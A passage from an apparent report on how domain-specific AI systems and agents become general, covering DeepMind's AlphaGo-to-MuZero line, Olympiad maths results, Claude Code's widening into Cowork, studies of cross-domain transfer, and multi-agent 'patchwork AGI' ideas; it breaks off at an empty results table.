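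## Systems built for one domain and their general successors

Purpose-built systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold should be the hardest domain-specific systems to widen, because they contain no general model. But DeepMind spent several years making AlphaGo more general, and its papers describe what each step required.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is hard for computers because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The policy network suggests promising moves, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. A search program then simulates many continuations. At each turn of a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

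Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u falls to a quarter of its starting value after three tries, so the search tries promising moves first but returns to them only if the results are good.

Much of AlphaGo's skill came from people. Its policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on a Go server, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The developers also supplied hand-made descriptions of each position. Learning from the human games took three weeks on 50 graphics processors, according to *Article Overview Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks*, a set of slides about the AlphaGo paper.

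In 2017 AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that it started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The search took over the role of teacher. It usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training makes the network imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

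(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network's move probabilities are p, and those produced by the search are π.

AlphaZero followed within two months and dropped the features that tied the method to Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from each one. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero left it out. It also allowed for draws and used almost identical settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

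The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. Only the algorithm was general, though, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The Go network could not process a chess position. It took a 19-by-19 board as input and chose among 362 moves, while the chess network took an 8-by-8 board and chose among 4,672.

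AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to simulate what would happen after a move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced this simulator with a learned one in a system called MuZero. Its central part is a function

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

that takes an internal state s and a possible action a, and predicts the reward r and the next state. The states need not look anything like the board, because training requires only that they help to predict rewards, results and good moves. MuZero was told which moves were legal in the real position, but had to learn for itself what could happen after that.

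MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method learned 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human level on a scale where random play scores zero.

| System | What DeepMind removed | What replaced it | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made features | Self-play from random moves | 3 days, or 40 for the strongest version |
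| AlphaZero | Go's symmetries, most tuning for a single game | One set of settings for three games | 5,064 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for 9 hours (chess), 12 (shogi) or 34 (Go) |
| MuZero | The rules used inside the search | A learned model of what each action leads to | 1,016 TPUs for each board game; 40 TPUs for 12 hours for each Atari game |

Most of this computing went into playing games rather than adjusting the network. For AlphaZero, 5,000 of the 5,064 chips were used only for self-play. Published totals are therefore hard to compare. One Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Zero's training at 6.5 × 10²⁰ calculations, while another Epoch AI page lists more than 10²³, probably because the table leaves out self-play.

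### Why the method stopped short of open-ended tasks

As DeepMind generalized its Go system, it removed almost everything specific to Go except the score. The training formula needs the actual result of each game, which the rules of Go provide. MuZero can also use points earned during a task, but something still has to award them. Nobody has an equivalent rule for judging whether a manager hired the right person.

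A system that learns from a video game's score has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to earn some points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through a long sequence of ladders and hazards before earning any. Human testers averaged 4,753 points, while MuZero scored zero. MuZero also scored zero on Pitfall!, another game where points are rare.

The method also needs an enormous amount of practice. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. This is feasible in a simulator that runs faster than real time and where losing does no damage, but few jobs have such a simulator.

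MuZero's learned simulator does not fully solve this problem, because MuZero had to play the real game to learn it, and it was less useful in Atari games than in board games. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to 100 times as long to search as it had in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the simulator was less accurate in Atari. An office would be much harder to simulate than Go or an Atari game.

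*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later versions of MuZero for environments that involve chance and for controlling video compression, a job with a measurable target. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards applies a similar idea to general models, but each version of MuZero had to learn its own task from scratch.

### General models overtake the specialists in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the problems and scored 28 out of 42, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The systems solved the hardest problem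 of the year, which only five students solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems.

AlphaProof extended AlphaGo's method to mathematical proof. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*, it combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, replaced the rules of Go. Scientific American reports that DeepMind used its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then trained by searching for steps that would prove or disprove each statement, gradually learning which kinds were useful.

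DeepMind needed a separate system for geometry, trained on artificially generated problems. People also had to translate the Olympiad's questions into formal language before the two systems could work on them. So even within school mathematics, DeepMind needed two specialized systems and human help to solve four problems.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president, who said graders found the model's solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI announced the same score for its own experimental general model, but that model's solutions were graded by former medallists rather than the contest's officials.

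The two years had different problems, so the rise from 28 to 35 is only a rough measure of improvement. The change in method matters more. Gemini read the questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and one model covered every branch of mathematics in the contest. It had some specialist preparation, including extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to consult. DeepMind used this preparation to make an already general model better at mathematics, rather than widening AlphaProof.

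The specialist systems remained useful. AlphaGeometry 2 later reached the level of gold-medal students on geometry, according to Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. By late 2026, however, general models were also writing proofs in Lean, which had been AlphaProof's speciality.

### What AlphaFold can and can't pass on

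In 2017 Silver and Hassabis named protein folding as a problem to which techniques like AlphaGo Zero's might apply. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, but it learned mainly from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories over several decades and collected in a public database. It did not learn by self-play, because there are no rules for judging whether a predicted structure is right, as there are for deciding who won a game of Go.

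Some of AlphaFold's components are useful in other domains. Its network uses attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to identify which parts of a protein affect each other, and attention can also be used on many other kinds of data whose parts interact. The trained weights are much harder to reuse, because they only convert a chain of amino acids, together with similar chains from other species, into atomic positions.

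Even widening AlphaFold modestly took substantial work. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. To do this, researchers replaced the part of the network that builds the structure and trained the new system on a wider range of molecules. It covers much more of biochemistry, but it still only predicts molecular structures.

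Specialisation also reduced the computing needed to train AlphaFold. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about a hundredth as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the same year. A laboratory that only wants protein structures has little reason to pay for a general system, and a general agent that needs a structure can run AlphaFold as a tool.

### One network for many tasks

DeepMind tried a more direct route to generality in 2022 with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* by Reed and colleagues. Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. It converted text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into one kind of sequence, and learned to predict what came next. The same weights could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks. This removed the need for a new network for each task, which had remained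 through MuZero.

Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. This breadth was impressive, but half an expert's score is often poor performance. The experts were mostly specialised AI agents, each built and trained for its task before Gato learned to imitate it, so Gato combined existing skills more than it produced new ones. Its conversation was also weak, which is unsurprising because it had far fewer weights and much less training than the leading language models of 2022.

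Later robot models started from a general model instead of a collection of specialists. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, took a model trained on images and text from the internet and trained it further on recordings of robots. Each movement was written as a short string of numbers. RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1, which lacked the internet training. It could pick out an object that appeared in none of the robot recordings because it had learned about such objects from the internet data.

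The RT-2 paper reports that the model learned no new physical movements from the internet. It could apply a grasp it already knew to a new object, but reading about knots did not teach it to tie them. Knowledge of objects and instructions therefore carries over to a robot much more easily than motor skill does. Motor skill also depends on the robot's joints, grippers and cameras, so a policy trained on one machine may need more data before it works on another.

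In 2025, the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could carry out long chores, such as tidying a kitchen or bedroom, in homes that were not in its training data. The model had learned from several types of robot and from internet data, which suggests that varied training can make physical skills more general too. It still made mistakes, and household tidying is a small part of what people do with their hands. These results make it plausible that general robot control will come from more data and better training, but further advances may still be needed.

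### The limited risk of cheap widening

If a system contains no general model, there is little risk that someone could add general capability with a little extra work. A person who obtained AlphaZero's chess weights would have an extremely strong chess player, but couldn't turn it into an assistant with a new prompt or a few days of fine-tuning. Each time such a system was widened, an expert team had to come up with a new idea and then train again.

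DeepMind went from AlphaGo's published paper to MuZero in less than four years, even though this required new research. Once a method is public, other teams can use it to build new specialist systems wherever they have a simulator and a score, including for harmful tasks. Restricting access to one trained system does little to prevent this.

The Olympiad results also suggest that a specialized system's general successor may be developed separately from it. AlphaProof showed very few signs of becoming general in 2024, yet a general model outscored it the following year.

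## Widening agents that run on general models

Most domain-specific agents on sale today run on a general model and are specialised mainly by their scaffold, so they are much easier to widen than AlphaGo or AlphaFold. The work needed to widen one depends on why it can't already do the new task. Giving it a missing password takes minutes, but adding a missing skill may require months of training or a better model.

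### Six ways to widen an agent

Suppose a company wants its billing agent to review supplier contracts as well. The company could make any of six changes, and would normally try the cheaper ones first. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Change | What the company does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Rewrites the text that limits the agent to billing | Minutes to hours |
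| New tools and permissions | Connects the contract archive and lets the agent open and edit files | Hours with a ready-made connector, weeks if the security needs redesigning |
| Added memory | Stores notes on suppliers and earlier disputes | Days of engineering, plus extra computing for each task |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of good contract reviews | Collecting the examples, plus a small fraction of the original training cost |
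| More reinforcement learning | Sets thousands of contract tasks that a program can check | Building the tasks and checks, plus up to millions of dollars of computing |
| New base model | Swaps in a more capable general model | Very little if someone already sells one; otherwise a training run that few companies can afford |

Written instructions can replace a surprising amount of programming. Felix Rieseberg, who works on Anthropic's Cowork agent, gives an example in Latent Space's podcast interview *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. His colleagues wanted a prototype to query the company's data warehouse. They wrote a text file explaining where to send requests and how to format them, rather than building a special tool, and the model worked out the rest. Anthropic later turned this method into a feature called skills, which are reusable text files of instructions. An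 agent can also write some of the instructions itself. One of the interviewers had Cowork upload his videos to YouTube and then write up the procedure as a skill.

Instructions don't help an agent that can't open the contracts. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* recommends the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to services such as Slack and Google Drive without custom code. Getting permission can take more effort than making the connection. Rieseberg says people give up when they have to authorise 25 connectors and half of those still don't allow the action they wanted.

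Memory helps an agent reuse what it has found out about a company, such as which suppliers tend to dispute late fees. It doesn't make the underlying model better at reading contracts. The memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested brought only modest gains.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself. The computing may be affordable, as it was for DeepSeek's first reasoning model, but good practice tasks are harder to get. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a public collection of tasks with automatic checks. They started with about 685,000 examples and kept 92,000 after removing duplicates, faulty answers and problems that were too easy or too hard. They kept only 3,600 of the 232,000 science questions. Good tasks for contract review would be even harder to get,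 because lawyers may disagree about which answer is right.

Tom Davidson, who also wrote the 2021 forecast based on historical frequencies, made an early attempt with colleagues to measure how much such changes help. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, including tools, prompting and scaffolds, and estimated how much more training computing would have produced the same gain. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The tenfold figure for reasoning models that Gundlach and colleagues cite is a newer estimate of the same kind.

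These multipliers apply to the benchmarks researchers used to measure them, so a company can't multiply them together to predict how well an agent will do in a new field. For example, a web browser may greatly improve a model's answers to factual questions but do nothing for its arithmetic.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much the easier changes can achieve. Anthropic built it to make its own programmers more productive. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and repeats these steps until the code works. Anthropic made this possible by giving the model access to a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer.

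A terminal is useful for more than programming. The command that searches a codebase can also search a folder of receipts, and a model that can write a script can use one to build a spreadsheet. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he had long considered Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He thought it mainly needed an interface that didn't put off non-programmers.

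By September 2025, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking. On 29 September the company renamed its toolkit for building other agents on Claude Code's scaffold from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK, acknowledging that the toolkit was already general. The renaming involved very little engineering. Anthropic's migration guide lists new package names and a new location for the documentation.

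Its announcement explains how a developer could use the toolkit to build an email agent. The developer adds tools that fetch and search messages, stores past conversations in a folder the agent can search, and writes code to check things such as whether an address is valid. The coding agent's scaffold does the rest, including running the basic loop, handling files and automatically summarising long histories. Anthropic suggests similar agents for finance, travel booking and customer support.

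Meanwhile, people with no interest in programming had started to use Claude Code. Anthropic's marketing and data teams were choosing it over the ordinary chat interface for complex tasks. In December 2025 Rieseberg and his colleagues noticed that more and more people were using it to manage expenses or organise notes. Anthropic responded by launching Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview" for subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month.

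Rieseberg's team kept Claude Code's loop and tools for Cowork and did not consider rebuilding them. They ran the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the user's own, where it could install whatever software it needed without asking users such as lawyers or marketing managers to approve each step. The user chooses which folders the agent can see, and the agent asks before taking significant actions. The team also connected it closely to Chrome, and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork*, mentions new skills for making documents and presentations.

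Most of the remaining differences were in the instructions. Office tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than coding tasks, so Cowork's instructions tell the model to plan more and to ask the user what they want before it spends hours on the wrong thing. Anthropic tests Claude Code mainly on programming, but it tests Cowork on work typical of finance and law offices. It also trains its models a little on the kind of work Cowork does, so the scaffold wasn't the only thing that changed.

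The team built the first version of Cowork in about ten days. Boris Cherny, who invented Claude Code, said that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of its code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks*. Rieseberg notes that the team assembled this version from the best parts of prototypes Anthropic had been building for at least a year and a half. A company without those prototypes would have needed longer, though any developer could already build on the same scaffold through the public toolkit.

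At its launch, Cowork could sort and rename a folder of downloads, turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet of expenses, and draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic kept widening it during 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January | Cheaper subscriptions, then team and enterprise plans |
| February | Windows version; standing instructions that apply to every session or to one folder |
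| August | Memory shared between Cowork and ordinary chat |
| September | Cowork and chat merged for individual subscribers |
| October | Merged version available to large organisations |
| November | Tools for joining video meetings and for shared whiteboards, spreadsheets and company data |

In the merged version, every conversation starts as a chat. When a task requires code or files, Claude continues in an isolated cloud workspace and returns the finished work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). Users no longer have to decide whether a job needs a chatbot or an agent. With the November additions, Claude can also join meetings as a participant and start on the work while people are still talking, according to TechRadar's *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes*.

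Anthropic's launch announcement for Cowork gives examples but no success rates, so it doesn't show how well Cowork does each job. At the time, many workers and managers were complaining that fixing the errors in AI tools' work took longer than the tools saved. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic responded that Cowork used the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers trusted for serious work.

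That is only partly reassuring, because much of a coding agent's reliability comes from running its code and seeing whether it fails. Anthropic's guide to building agents recommends giving them clear rules to check their work against, and warns that having a second model judge the output is generally not very robust. For a report drafted from scattered notes, a second model's judgment is often the best check available. Widening the scaffold let the agent take on office work but didn't give it an equivalent of the programmer's tests. This fits the AA-Briefcase results, in which Claude Fable rarely got an office task entirely right.

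### Whether training in one domain improves others

Cowork runs on a model that was already general, so it doesn't show whether training a model for one kind of work makes it better at another, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer were strong, training an agent only on contracts might also make it better at accounting.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer by training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. They used supervised fine-tuning to train some copies to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one set with long reasoning and one without. They trained a further copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

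| Version of the model | Mathematics (%) | Other reasoning (%) | Tasks needing little reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned on short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual test scores. The paper lists 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, which doesn't match the four scores it gives. With either figure, reinforcement learning raised the average in all three groups, while in one case fine-tuning more than halved the score on simpler tasks. Among more than 20 publicly available models, those trained by reinforcement learning also consistently transferred better, whatever their size or architecture.

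This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produces itself. It makes the model use some of its existing ways of solving a problem more often, whereas fine-tuning pushes it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also shifted many words unrelated to the task. On mathematics, they measured a shift in the model's internal representations of 8.5 after reinforcement learning and about 20 after fine-tuning.

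This explanation is incomplete. On the simpler tasks, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on long solutions shifted the representations by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2). Yet one version scored 53.2 per cent on those tasks and the other 21.1 per cent, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference in scores.

Some of the apparent transfer may also have little to do with mathematics. On a test of planning, the untrained model scored 10.7 per cent, and all three trained versions scored between 65 and 70. Three quite different kinds of mathematical training are unlikely to have taught planning equally well. The original was a raw model that had never learned to answer questions properly, so the training may just have taught it to give a usable answer. Without the planning test, the average gain in other reasoning was 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and just under one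 point for fine-tuning on long solutions. The losses could be exaggerated for the same reason. One fine-tuned version scored 2.3 per cent on a test of spotting false statements, so low that it may often have failed to answer in the required form.

Cheng and colleagues allowed for this problem by training each model until its accuracy stopped rising, well after it had learned to follow the instructions. They used two Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. For each of Guru's six domains, they trained a separate copy of each model on 3,000 examples and tested it on the other domains.

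The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on another domain. They needed training data from the same domain to improve meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables, or predicting what a program would do without running it. The pattern was much the same in both sizes of model. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. The internet contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so the models already had abilities in those domains that almost any reasoning practice could bring out. They had seen much less of the other three.

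Many jobs resemble logic puzzles more than school mathematics in this respect. Much of what an experienced insurance adjuster knows, for example, may never have appeared online. Training an agent on contracts might then do little for its work on insurance claims, even though both involve careful reading. The experiment also found that selecting harder training problems improved results in the trained domain but reduced transfer to others, so a company that tunes an agent for its specialty may make it less general without noticing.

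Games test transfer more cleanly because they can have almost no subject matter in common with the later exam. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, which it played against copies of itself. It improved by 8.6 per cent in mathematics and 8.4 per cent in general reasoning, although it had practised neither. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games helped less. The researchers credit habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as working case by case and calculating expected values. A stronger model that had already learned to reason gained only about 2 per cent, which suggests that much of the benefit came from bringing out habits the smaller model had not yet learned to use reliably.

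All three experiments used small models and mostly short questions, so they don't show how much transfer to expect when a frontier company trains a far larger model on long tasks. METR's finding in November 2026 that leading models were weaker at judgement than at coding comes closer to that situation, although it wasn't a controlled experiment. If transfer were strong enough for narrow training to produce a general worker, so much training on code should have left a smaller gap between the two skills.

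### Whether the base model sets the ceiling

The evidence so far fits the view that widening an agent can redirect abilities its model already has, or restore ones its scaffold had blocked, but can't supply abilities that no model has. If so, the danger of someone turning a narrow agent into a general one with few resources would depend on how general the base model already was.

Suppose a model could do a share m of the tasks in some job if it had an ideal scaffold, and its present scaffold lets it do a share s of those. The agent then completes

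m × s

of the job. If m is 60 per cent and s is 10 per cent, it completes 6 per cent. New instructions and tools could raise that to 60 per cent, a tenfold improvement for perhaps a few days' work. They couldn't raise it further, because the other 40 per cent of tasks are beyond the model.

Claude Code's history supports this picture. *NGENT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents were still confined to their own domains even when they ran on o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Agents that were good at using tools were often poor at coding, and good coding agents were often poor at using tools. The paper predicted that researchers would soon combine these specialists, since nearly all used similar transformers and interchangeable parts. By September, Anthropic was offering one scaffold for many kinds of agent. But the rush of non-programmers to Claude Code came in December,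 soon after Claude Opus 4.5 was released, which suggests that a better model did more to widen the agent's use than any change to the scaffold. Word of mouth could also explain some of that growth.

Rieseberg believes that models can already do far more than people use them for, partly for lack of the right tools. He calls this gap an overhang, and it corresponds to a low value of s. He doubts that elaborate scaffolds to correct a model's weaknesses are worth building, because the next model may not have those weaknesses. He prefers to give the model broad access, make that access safe, and wait for the next release. His employer sells the models, so he has an interest in this view, but his team's experience with Cowork is consistent with it.

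The main difficulty with the argument is that nobody can observe m directly. When a model fails, an untried scaffold might have let it succeed, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. A scaffold can also combine abilities into something the model never managed in one attempt. For example, making a model check each step could let it finish much longer tasks. In practice this is a new capability, even though the model could already do the steps and the checking.

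Extra training raises a similar question, which researchers examine by letting a model attempt each problem many times. If it succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time looks incapable if it tries once, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 50 per cent, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. Several studies that Cheng and colleagues cite suggest that reinforcement learning mostly works this way. Models improved even when researchers rewarded them at random or trained them on a single example, which could hardly have taught them much.

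Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that reinforcement learning can add skills, at least in a domain the model saw little of in pretraining. They used zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. After training, both of their models solved puzzles that the original models had not solved in many attempts. But the results depended on the task and on settings that control how much the model's attempts differ, and failing in 256 attempts doesn't prove that the original models had no chance of success.

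AlphaZero is a clearer counterexample. Its chess shows that reinforcement learning, with enough practice, can produce an ability that no human or machine had before. So the argument that widening can't supply new abilities is too strong if it covers every kind of training. It holds much better for widening through instructions, tools and memory.

Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, a batch of 64 attempts will contain at least one solution 47 per cent of the time, which training can then reinforce. If the chance is one in 10,000, that figure falls to 0.6 per cent, and nearly all the computation is wasted. A developer can start with easier versions of a task, but someone has to design them and find a way to check the results.

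Developers can raise the limit that the underlying model sets on an agent, but this usually takes much more work than widening the agent within that limit. A company could probably widen its billing agent to handle contracts in a few days, because current models already read contracts fairly well. It couldn't use the same methods to make the agent learn the business over several years as an employee does, because that would require a working method of continual learning.

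The same reasoning suggests that the number of narrow agents on the market is a poor measure of the risk. A thousand billing agents that run on a weak model have little hidden capability between them, while a single one that runs on a very capable model may need only new instructions and a few passwords to do dangerous work. A better model also raises the limit on what every agent built on it could do. Many companies will adopt it simply to get more reliable billing, and their agents will become easier to widen even if nobody intended that.

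## Many specialised agents working as one general system

A group of agents could have general capability before any single agent has it. Human organisations already work this way. A hospital can treat almost any illness, although none of its doctors could do so alone. If AI agents can combine their skills in the same way, the limits of a billing agent may be a poor guide to what it could help a larger group do.

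### Dividing a task between specialists

One agent, usually called the orchestrator, splits the task into parts and sends each part to the specialist most likely to do it well. The specialists share their results. The orchestrator, or a separate checking agent, then looks for wrong or inconsistent results and sends them back for correction.

Suppose a company asks three specialist agents whether it should buy a small bakery for £400,000. The contracts agent reports that the landlord can end the lease if the business changes hands. The accounts agent finds steady profits and values the business at £450,000, assuming that it carries on trading. The property agent confirms that the building is sound. Each report is correct, and the price looks good. But if the landlord ends the lease, the bakery loses its premises and the valuation no longer holds. Someone has to connect the clause in the lease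 with the assumption in the accounts, and none of the three agents was given that job.

An orchestrator could notice the problem and request a new valuation, but only if it understood enough about both law and accounting. A checklist would also work for bakeries, but not for a kind of task nobody had foreseen. So a group of narrow specialists may still need one fairly general member.

Hand-offs add errors too. If each specialist is right 95 per cent of the time, all three are right 86 per cent of the time. If the group also needs two hand-offs that each work 90 per cent of the time, its success rate falls to 69 per cent. A checker that caught and repaired half the failures would raise it to about 85 per cent.

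### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become general without anyone building a general agent. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that would eventually cover everything people wanted done. A translation service, for example, might know more history and chemistry than any person but use that knowledge only to translate.

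A fixed collection of services would eventually be given a task that none of them could do, so Drexler's model includes services that develop new ones. These would interpret a request, suggest designs, build and test a system, and upgrade it after release. Drexler saw little reason to build a general agent as well, since the services could do the same work and developers could test each one before releasing it.

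The model still requires scientific advances. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", even as AI automated more of the routine research. But the model reduces the need for each deployed system to learn on the job. A developer could collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better driver centrally and send it to every car. This works well when many copies face similar conditions, but it would help less with an agent that had to learn the habits of one office. The central retraining could also still cause forgetting.

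### Why a single agent might win

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted many of its conclusions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent. Combining them for an unfamiliar task would require a broad understanding of the world, as it does in the bakery example. He also expected companies to remove people from the process to speed it up. He thought unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services because their internal structure would be more efficient.

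Ngo also argued that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals with open-ended goals. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, because evolution selected organisms that reproduced, whereas companies select products that people will buy. A defender of Drexler can also answer the point about coordination by splitting coordination into bounded services, with one choosing the specialists and another checking their work. It is unclear how well this would work for a task whose parts nobody had identified in advance.

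Drexler pointed out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, not individuals. But people form organisations partly because nobody has time to learn all trades. A model pretrained on text about every trade has less need to specialise.

This problem became more serious as general models improved. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the report, objects that Drexler neglected these models, also called foundation models. His report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In a later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler extended his account to large language models but still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

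The two views are compatible if many services run on the same model. A company's billing agent and contracts agent may be the same general model with different instructions. Customers would see separate services, as Drexler predicted, but the services would get most of their generality from the shared model.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) developed a newer version of the idea in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do any task people routinely do, although no single agent is an AGI. Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as a route from AGI to superintelligence, but in the patchwork view a collective could come before any individual AGI.

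A patchwork needs agents with complementary skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect the market to supply them, because the best models cost too much for most jobs, and businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Scaffolds also encourage specialisation, since a scaffold designed for one field may make an agent worse at other work.

The agents must also be able to find each other and exchange work. An orchestrator could direct them, or they could look up other agents in a directory and buy their services. Shared standards make this easier. The Model Context Protocol already connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate with each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse, delaying patchwork AGI. Electricity and information technology also needed years of costly reorganisation before they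 paid off.

Their example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. An orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. However, a single agent like Claude Cowork can already search, read documents and run code. The group overcomes the limits of each member's tools, but a developer could also do this by giving one agent all the tools.

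Patchwork AGI could develop gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. In the sudden case, the network would become general without anyone retraining or widening any specialist. People might also do some of the tasks the agents couldn't. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

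Testing agents one at a time could not reveal such a system. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether a group routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

A group of agents can overcome some of a single agent's limits more easily than others. Ten agents can read ten times as many documents as one, and a legal agent can supply knowledge that an accounting agent lacks. But if none of them can tell a promising research direction from a poor one, dividing the research among them is unlikely to help. Shared notes would let the group keep information for longer but would not change the models' weights.

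### When groups beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when coordination between agents helps. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Single agents and groups had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

The groups took four forms. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. Centralised groups had an orchestrator, while in decentralised groups the agents debated with each other. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator but also let the other agents talk to each other. The table shows how much the best and worst forms changed the average score relative to a single agent.

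| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent's score (%) | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
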